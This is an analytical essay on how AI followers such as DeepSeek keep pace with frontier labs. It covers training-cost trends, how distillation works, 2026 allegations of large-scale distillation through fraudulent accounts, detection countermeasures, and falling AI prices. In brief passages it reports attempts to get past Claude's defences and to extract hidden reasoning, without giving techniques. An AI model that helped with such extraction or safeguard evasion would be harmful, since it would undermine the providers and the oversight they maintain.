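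Amodei thought V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that better methods and chips cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before DeepSeek trained V3, so an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by then. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet, by about as much as if its training budget had been halved. By these estimates, V3 would have been on trend if it cost about eight times less than the American models of a year earlier.

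Eight times V3's $5.6 million training cost is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 was exactly on trend, and if Sonnet cost less, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted. Amodei would not give an exact number for Sonnet, but his figure of "a few" tens of millions makes it plausible that V3 was on trend at best, as he claimed.

But his conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In a 2020 paper, his own team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 would have been well ahead of the trend, since it would count as ordinary only if Sonnet had cost less than about $19 million. Amodei said that progress had probably sped up since 2020 and that the older estimate left out gains from hardware. Both points are reasonable, but the fourfold rate was still a guess. He also had an interest in the answer, because his company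 competes with DeepSeek and his essay defended the export controls that a true leap would have called into question.

Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reached a similar view. It estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies and noted that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024. Amodei estimated the lag at seven to ten months. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

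Amodei treated R1 separately from V3. He wrote that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so for a while any company with a good base model could build a reasoning model cheaply. DeepSeek's $294,000 bill for R1 supports this claim. But he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

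### What V4 added

DeepSeek kept V3's basic design for its next few releases. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same number of parameters for the March 2025 revision of V3, and LMMarketCap's *DeepSeek R1 0528* gives the same number for the May revision of R1. A much larger model, V4, followed in April 2026. If R1 had been a lucky success in a new field, V4 should have been further behind the frontier than R1 was.

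V4-Pro, the larger of V4's two versions, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula Epoch AI used for V3, its main training took about three times as much computation as V3's. DeepSeek again used the reinforcement learning method behind R1, this time to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, which it then merged into one.

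In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that its model's reasoning was three to six months behind the best closed models, less than the eight months that CAISI measured. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cited an estimate of roughly seven months for the American lead over China and saw no evidence in V4 that the lead was shrinking. These figures are close to the six to ten months that Epoch AI and Amodei had estimated for V3. Over sixteen months, DeepSeek kept pace with the frontier but did not clearly narrow the gap.

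DeepSeek also still lagged in factual knowledge. V4 scored 57.9 percent on a later version of the factual test, against 75.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the newsletter post *Model Drop*. The gap of about 18 points is similar to the one between R1 and o1. DeepSeek seems to catch up quickly in skills it can train by checking answers, and more slowly in knowledge, which depends more on a model's size.

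V4's price advantage was clearly much smaller than R1's 27 to 1. *DeepSeek-V4 arrives with near state-of-the-art intelligence* put V4's cost at about one sixth that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. After DeepSeek updated the smaller V4-Flash that summer, *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model of similar ability. V4-Flash cost $0.03 per benchmark task and Luna cost $0.05, after OpenAI had cut its prices. These comparisons use different measures, so they cannot show exactly how fast the advantage shrank.

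By then DeepSeek had also lost its lead among open-weight developers to companies doing much the same thing. Fortune (2026) noted that Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, the company behind Z.ai, had all released strong open models that year. DeepSeek's updated V4-Flash scored 50 on an index of practical tasks, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57.

Investors seem to have changed their minds about what a cheap Chinese model means for chipmakers. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4 percent on the day DeepSeek released V4, according to the newsletter essay *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment*. This was only one day, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise does not fit well with the fear that cheaper training would destroy demand for chips.

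The later evidence on cost favours Amodei. DeepSeek needed much more computing to stay in the same relative position, as his account would predict. His forecast about reasoning models has held up less well. He gave no date, but fifteen months after R1 several companies were still releasing strong reasoning models, and DeepSeek's were still only months behind.

Amodei's account of V3 also gives a reason to expect short leads. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a model that costs $45 million today will cost about $11 million to match in a year and less than $3 million in two. The leader can stay ahead only by spending the savings on better models, which Amodei expected every leading company to do.

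## How does distillation help a follower, and how far does it go?

American AI companies and officials often explain short leads by saying that followers train their models on the leaders' output. If that is the main reason followers keep up, they would slow down when the leaders did, but if it is a minor reason, they are closer to independent rivals.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

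Distillation began as a way to make a company's own models smaller and cheaper to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small "student" network to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher".

A language model gives each possible next token a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

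*T* is the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher scores "Canberra" at 4, "Sydney" at 2 and "Tuesday" at 0. The probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 percent at a temperature of 1, and about 67, 24 and 9 percent at a temperature of 2. The small probabilities help the student by showing that Sydney is a plausible mistake and Tuesday is not. Raising the temperature makes them large enough to influence training.

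The student has its own probabilities, *q*, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

*L* = −(1 − *λ*) log *q*(correct token) + *λT*² Σᵢ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which pushes the student to give the correct token a high probability at a temperature of 1. The second term compares the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature *T*, and is zero when they match and grows as they diverge. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the terms, and *T*² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

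Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it learned from the teacher's probabilities. They also trained a student without any images of a 3. After they corrected a single parameter, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

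A company can use this method with its own models or with open-weight ones, because it can read all of their scores. It cannot use the method with a rival's closed model. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the research institute Ai2, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to such models do not give customers the information the method needs.

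When people say that a Chinese company distilled Claude or ChatGPT, they mean a simpler method. The company collects the teacher's written answers to many questions and trains its own model to predict those answers token by token. In the formula, *λ* is zero and the "correct token" is whichever one the teacher wrote. The student sees "Canberra" but not the probability the teacher gave "Sydney", so it needs more examples to learn the same thing.

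Lambert prefers to call this synthetic data, and considers it perhaps the most useful tool AI researchers have for improving models day to day. Much of it is mundane, such as using a strong model to clean up a large body of text and then training on the result.

### Learning from reasoning and from grades

A student model learns far more from a reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers, than from the answer alone. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, which gives almost no information about how to find it. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that data without these traces would be very hard to train on.

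The training sets used for distillation have grown. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists Stanford's Alpaca, from 2023, at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

Closed developers therefore have good reason to hide their models' reasoning traces, as OpenAI did with o1. Google stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning, and Lambert thinks it probably feared distillation. The traces of open-weight reasoning models are visible, so a company can collect those instead.

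A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and the grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. This extends the method behind DeepSeek's R1 to subjects such as writing, where no program can check the answer. A run the size of R1-Zero's would take about 5.3 million grades.

A newer technique, on-policy distillation, has the student write an answer and then uses the teacher's probabilities to correct it at every token. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes this feedback as denser than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but notes that it usually pushes the student to imitate the teacher unconditionally. Because the technique needs those probabilities, companies use it mainly with models they control. DeepSeek used it to merge the specialist models behind V4.

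### What imitation transfers

The best-known sceptical result is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023). They trained open models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. More imitation data could also make them less accurate on factual questions.

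The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters mistook that style for ability. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from improving their underlying models than from collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

Two years later, a very small amount of distillation seemed to achieve much more. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when the researchers also made it work longer before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 45 percent.

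These results are compatible. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so Qwen2.5 must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. The traces taught it to reason with that knowledge at greater length and to check its work. Gudibande and colleagues used weaker models, which had less knowledge to draw out. The gain in s1 was also smaller where knowledge mattered more. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 49 to 60 percent, well short of o1-preview's 73.

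DeepSeek's original R1 paper compared distillation with reinforcement learning as ways to improve a smaller model. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47 percent on AIME after reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained on R1's output scored 72.6 percent. Distillation worked better, but the distilled model still scored below R1, which reached 79.8 percent.

By 2026 distillation had become one of several stages in training a model. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) found it in wide use in the training of that year's frontier models, often with a company's own larger model as the teacher. A list of published methods compiled by Interconnects shows the other stages involved. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on example answers, then used three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, long tasks with tools, and general behaviour. Moonshot also trained Kimi K2.5 on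 example answers first, then used reinforcement learning in coding, vision and other areas.

A rival's output can help most as a source of example answers. Lambert thinks this kind of distillation is most useful when a model enters a new field, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. Learning from a few good solutions lets the student model succeed occasionally, which it must do for reinforcement learning to work. After that, he writes, there is still "a ton of work" to do before the model performs like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

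### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's output without permission.

The cost column below gives estimates. They assume 2,000 output tokens per exchange at $25 per million tokens and exclude input costs.

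| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What they targeted, according to Anthropic | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | $7,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | $170,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Long coding tasks, use of tools | $650,000 |

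On these assumptions, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens and cost $800,000. Lambert assumed longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would raise the cost to between $4 million and $10 million. Even this is very small compared with the leaders' spending. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

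DeepSeek's share was tiny, at 150,000 exchanges. If it had used them all to grade a training run like R1-Zero's, they would have covered less than 3 percent of the run. Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible and thought a small team had probably been experimenting. Volume alone can mislead, since 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to change a model's behaviour in s1. But DeepSeek had already built R1 by the time of these exchanges, so it had less to gain from examples that first teach a model to reason.

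The evidence on MiniMax is stronger. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It also says that when it launched a new model of its own, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax probably wouldn't have done that if the teacher's output made no difference.

Two other American companies made similar claims that month. According to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood, OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distill its models. Google reported that attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities had increased over the previous year, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

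In a White House memorandum of 23 April, science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, based mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The memorandum conceded that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International reported Kratsios's concern that the copies could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, with their safeguards removed.

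The alleged volumes then grew sharply. In September Anthropic named seven Chinese developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which would cost about $7.6 million on the assumptions above. It attributed 23 million to Moonshot and 3.4 million to Z.ai. DeepSeek's figure was 12.1 million in 14 days, about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February, so Lambert's judgement about DeepSeek's earlier use does not apply to the summer. Some of these exchanges may not have been for training data, because Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's replies.

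The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's claims as "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). But in private, Chinese officials told American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. They made no firm commitments.

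Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that the company had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case against it. American companies also distill each other's models. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly" (Lambert, *The distillation panic*, Interconnects).

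The allegations can be true even if the accusers are hypocritical. But almost all of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported the chip controls that it says distillation undermines.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

American officials have made the strongest claims about distillation. One told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In a September advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

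Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. This evidence does not come from the accusers, and it shows that Chinese researchers openly use American models for training. In one project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model. But the projects Reuters described adapt existing models, so they are weak evidence of how companies build their flagship models.

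The most direct case against the official view is *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, which also distills other companies' models. It argues that distilled data mostly helps a model get started, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, as with R1-Zero. If American companies cut off access, Chinese ones could pay experts at home to write solutions, as American developers already do through firms such as Scale and Mercor, though distillation is popular because it is much cheaper.

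Lambert (2026) wrote on 17 February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that distillation probably explained a large part of how open models kept pace. After Anthropic published its figures a week later, he wrote that he would not call it a crucial factor in the later stages of Chinese companies' training. By August he thought its influence was shrinking. He also noted that Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably come out too late for its outputs to help train GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

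Estimates of algorithmic progress give another way to judge how much of a follower's savings in computation distillation has to explain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, between Amodei's two rates of 1.68-fold and fourfold. At 2.8-fold a year, a follower six months behind needs about 60 percent of the computation the leader used.

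A Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, put 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in the United States and 14 percent in China, a ratio of more than five to one. If training runs differed by the same ratio, algorithmic progress would take about 19 months to make up the difference, or 14 months at Amodei's fourfold annual rate. Researchers mostly measure lags of four to eight months.

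Distillation may explain some of the discrepancy, but the calculation probably overstates the discrepancy's size. The share of a country's chips that a company devotes to a single training run varies. American companies use a lot of capacity to serve customers and run experiments, and followers can skip experiments when they already know the results.

Followers learn those results in several ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that the organisations with the most computing power developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, and that companies with less can replicate them. Chinese developers also publish their methods and build on each other's. Lambert contrasts this with Silicon Valley, where technical secrets spread when employees of different companies talk after work.

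Open weights also help followers. A company can download a strong model and continue training it, as the s1 researchers did with Qwen, or use it as a teacher. American companies sometimes learn from Chinese models this way too. Lambert writes in *The distillation panic* that Nvidia largely distilled its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight ones.

The best test of how much distillation helps a follower would be to stop it and see what happens, and something like that may have begun in late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

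Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said that new American limits on Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres could delay it until early 2027 or later. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week. This account comes from one anonymous source, and the effects of the safeguards are hard to separate from those of the chip limits, but it suggests a delay of weeks or months.

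Distillation therefore probably saves followers some months when they enter a new field, and much less once they can do the training themselves. A saving of months matters when the whole lag is only about half a year. Distillation does not explain why Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier to benefit from it, and it probably has little to do with the leads of a few weeks among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

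### What a follower cannot copy

Through distillation, a follower can learn only from models the leader serves to customers. While a leader keeps a model in-house, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for seven months, followers have no outputs to collect. They also need time to train and test their own model on the data, so distillation alone cannot eliminate the lag. If the leader released nothing new, a follower that relied on distillation would run out of new skills to copy.

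The experiments above suggest that distillation transfers style and ways of working more easily than knowledge, which matches DeepSeek's persistent weakness on factual questions. Training on copied answers can even make a student model worse. Lambert says researchers have seen this many times, and that working out how to use another model's output is itself a research problem.

The strongest model is often not the best teacher. According to Lambert, researchers building two leading open training sets struggled to update their methods to use the most capable models, and a smaller one often worked better. Followers may therefore lose less than expected if a leader withholds only its best model.

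A student model seldom outperforms its teacher by copying alone, since its training loss is lowest when their outputs match, but it can if it also learns in other ways. Lambert gives the example of a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus. He believes this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus. He thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models could pass American ones in a similar way.

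Relying on a teacher may also hold a follower back. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Lambert's *The distillation panic* relays an argument from Kevin Xu, of the investment firm Interconnected Capital, that Chinese companies will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead if they are addicted to distillation. On this view, cutting them off might give America a short-term advantage but create stronger rivals later. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Xu predicts that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent start-ups than for large technology companies with their own data.

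### Countermeasures and their costs

Anthropic says it has built systems to detect patterns typical of distillation, tightened checks on some kinds of account, and begun sharing information with other developers and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's output less useful for training without making it worse for customers. Some of this seems to work. According to Anthropic, as reported by Infobae, Z.ai first targeted the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but switched to the older Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defences harder to get past.

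These measures also affect customers who have done nothing wrong. In October, Anthropic stopped users from altering the earlier parts of a conversation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), which some developers have legitimate reasons to do. According to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*, Anthropic had quietly introduced an earlier system in March that looked for signs of a connection to China, and withdrew it amid criticism after a researcher discovered it. Detection also requires the company to watch closely how people use its product.

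Wildeford and Bearman recommend identity checks for heavy users, limits on suspicious requests, and lawsuits against companies that resell access. A leader could go further and offer its best models only inside its own products, where it has more control. Lambert thinks no leading company will risk this, because selling direct access to the models is too important to its business.

Companies could detect more distillation if they pooled what they know, but Just Security reports that they have shared little because they are wary of antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Just Security proposes that the government issue guidance like its 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information.

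The April memorandum committed the government to sharing information with companies, helping them coordinate, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposed no penalties. A bill that a House committee had advanced the day before would require the government to identify and publicly list the companies responsible, and would allow the president to impose sanctions. According to Zhou, as of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. American suppliers need a licence to export controlled technology to companies on that list.

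Putting a company on the Entity List might not do much. The Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the company later released GLM-5.2, which was about half a year behind the frontier.

Stronger sanctions would have greater drawbacks. Just Security, which supports them, warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process. Sanctions that froze a Chinese developer's assets would also create legal problems for American companies that have built products on its open-weight models.

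Lambert is more worried about rules that treat all distillation as theft. He supports stopping companies that break into models to extract hidden reasoning, but he would call that abuse or jailbreaking rather than distillation, because smaller companies and university researchers distill models all the time. He estimates that if legal risk drove Chinese open-weight models out of the United States, building widely used replacements would take at least six months, and many researchers would have moved to closed systems by then.

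## How fast have AI prices fallen, and does the leader still profit?

A follower that catches up usually charges less than the leader, as DeepSeek did with R1. How much this hurts the leader depends on which price is falling. The price of a given level of capability has fallen sharply, while the price of the newest model has risen at times and fallen at others. The price of a finished task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses.

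### The price of a fixed capability

Epoch AI takes a benchmark score that a well-known model reached, finds the cheapest model at each later date that scored at least as well, and fits a trend to those models' prices. It averages the prices of input and output tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token.

The best-known example of falling AI prices starts with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scored 64.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

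| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, revised (OpenAI) | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open weights) | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B (Google) | $0.07 |

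The price fell 286-fold over 23 months, or about 19-fold a year (21-fold using the exact dates). Much of the fall came in the first three months, when OpenAI cut its own price tenfold before any rival appeared in the series. From March 2023, the price fell about eightfold a year.

Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching many different scores on six benchmarks and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The highest rates come from short periods. For example, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions cost $6 per million tokens in June 2024, 48 cents with DeepSeek's V3 that December, and 18 cents with a Google model in February 2025. That 33-fold fall in under eight months is equivalent to more than 200-fold a year. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest falls would last.

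Its method also ignores how many tokens a model needs to reach a score, so it left out reasoning models, which use many more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on the benchmark. It found that the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. The software engineering result is less certain because it rests on only 19 models.

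In a later Epoch AI study that also counted tokens, Emberson and Roodman put the fall at about 13-fold a year since 2023. It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that the lowest price of a given capability falls roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a capability costs about a third as much after six months, roughly the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

### What a typical seller charges

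These figures follow only the cheapest model at each date, but most customers do not buy the cheapest one. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how the price of a given level of ability changed across the whole market. Zhu gave each model an ability score based on its benchmark results and fitted this equation to the list prices:

log *pₑₜ* = *α* + *βθₑ* + *δₜ* + *εₑₜ*

Here *pₑₜ* is the price of model *e* in month *t*, *θₑ* is its ability, and *β* measures how much price rises with ability. The main term, *δₜ*, measures how the price of the same ability has changed by month *t*. The constant *α* sets the starting level, and *εₑₜ* is what the equation leaves unexplained.

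From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, while improvements in the average model's ability were worth 0.58 a year. The price of a given level of ability therefore fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40 percent. An index that tracked only price changes for existing models fell just 7 percent a year.

Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, a better model arrives at about the same price as the one it surpasses. Half the total fall came in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when the smaller versions of GPT-5 did. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

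A 40 percent annual fall is a 1.7-fold fall, far slower than tenfold. Zhu counted expensive models too, but that explains only part of the difference, because the lowest prices also fell slowly. The lowest price for a model better than the typical one of January 2025 fell 37 percent a year, and the lowest price for a model in the top quarter fell 57 percent. But neither standard was close to the frontier, and Gundlach and colleagues also found slow falls at low levels of ability. Their weakest group of models became 1.7 times cheaper each year, while their strongest became 31 times cheaper. The price of a capability probably falls steeply while it is new and more slowly once it is cheap.

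Zhu's estimate ranges from 29 to 59 percent a year, depending on how one treats errors in the ability scores and which benchmarks one trusts. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed signs that newer models might have trained on the questions. List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

### The newest model and the finished task

The price of the newest model, by contrast, has both fallen and risen. By Epoch AI's weighting, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023, GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then cost $26.25. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that listed prices now range from 1 cent per million input tokens for the cheapest models to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro. It puts the median listed price at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, but much of that fall is probably due to the many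 small models released since.

Customers have spent the savings from falling prices on better models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. They found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant. A later version of the study, quoted in asator's blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that the typical model in use became markedly more capable during 2025.

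The best models also use more tokens. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on AI testing, explained that a reasoning model often becomes more accurate the longer it works on a problem. If the price per million tokens halves from $20 to $10 but the model writes 50,000 tokens per answer instead of 5,000, the cost of an answer rises from 10 cents to 50 cents.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the frontier models of the day on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. On graduate-level science questions, about half of the progress they measured came with higher spending per run. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

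Customers care most about the price of a finished task, which is the hardest of the three to measure. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version of the calculation suggested that the price of a task had fallen and two suggested that it had risen, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which was right. Zhu had only one token count for each model, taken in July or August 2026, and had to assume that it was the same in earlier months. The paper's November revision withdrew the result on task prices reported in the first version in August.

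Emberson and Roodman's finding that prices fall 13-fold a year is better evidence than Zhu's that routine tasks are getting cheaper. Their method finds the cheapest way to get a given result across models and settings, whereas Zhu's trend rests on 87 models, only 14 of which had task prices. But neither study includes the price of an open-ended job, such as a week of programming, where a stronger model might save money by needing less correction.

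### Why prices fall

Cheaper computing explains a small part of the fall. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but does about 200 times the work, making it about 37 times more cost-effective. That is an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year over roughly nine years, compared with a fivefold or tenfold yearly fall in AI prices.

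Better methods matter more. They include smaller models that match larger old ones, distillation, and designs such as the mixture of experts that DeepSeek used. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the contribution of better methods from the prices of open-weight models, because competition among hosting companies should keep those prices close to running costs. After subtracting the effect of cheaper chips, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better methods, close to the 2.8-fold annual saving that other researchers found for training.

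Competition accounts for some of the rest. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models for customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 offering some of the same open-weight models. The venture capital firm a16z argued in 2024 that rival hosts of open models were cutting profit margins throughout the industry. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open-weight ones, which suggests that closed developers had room to cut their margins. However, Epoch AI found no clear evidence that thinner margins explained the price falls up to early 2025.

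Open-weight models can also hold down prices without winning many customers. Industry analyst Patience (2026) argues in the newsletter *Patience on AI* that their existence limits what other providers can charge. A customer who can credibly threaten to move to a cheaper model may get a discount without moving.

Some prices may be below cost. Zhu found that one new model had three prices at the same time, and the lowest was a temporary launch discount from its developer. Companies may also accept losses to win customers. In 2026 OpenAI cut the prices of its newest models to attract business customers, a market where Anthropic was ahead, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká*. The cuts don't prove that OpenAI sold tokens for less than they cost to produce, and neither do its overall losses, because its expenses include training models it has yet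 to sell. But if some discounts are subsidies, part of the fall in prices could reverse when investors become less patient.

### Who earns money

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very quickly while rivals stayed close behind. The table shows their unaudited results for the third quarter of 2026, as reported by CzechCrunch and by *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian account based on American press reports.

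| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Does the loss include staff pay in shares? | No | Yes |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The gap in revenue is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales. Counting OpenAI's share awards would add another $2.6 billion to the gap in losses. OpenAI's revenue grew by more than $3 billion over the quarter, but its loss widened by $0.8 billion.

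Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but returned to a loss in the third.

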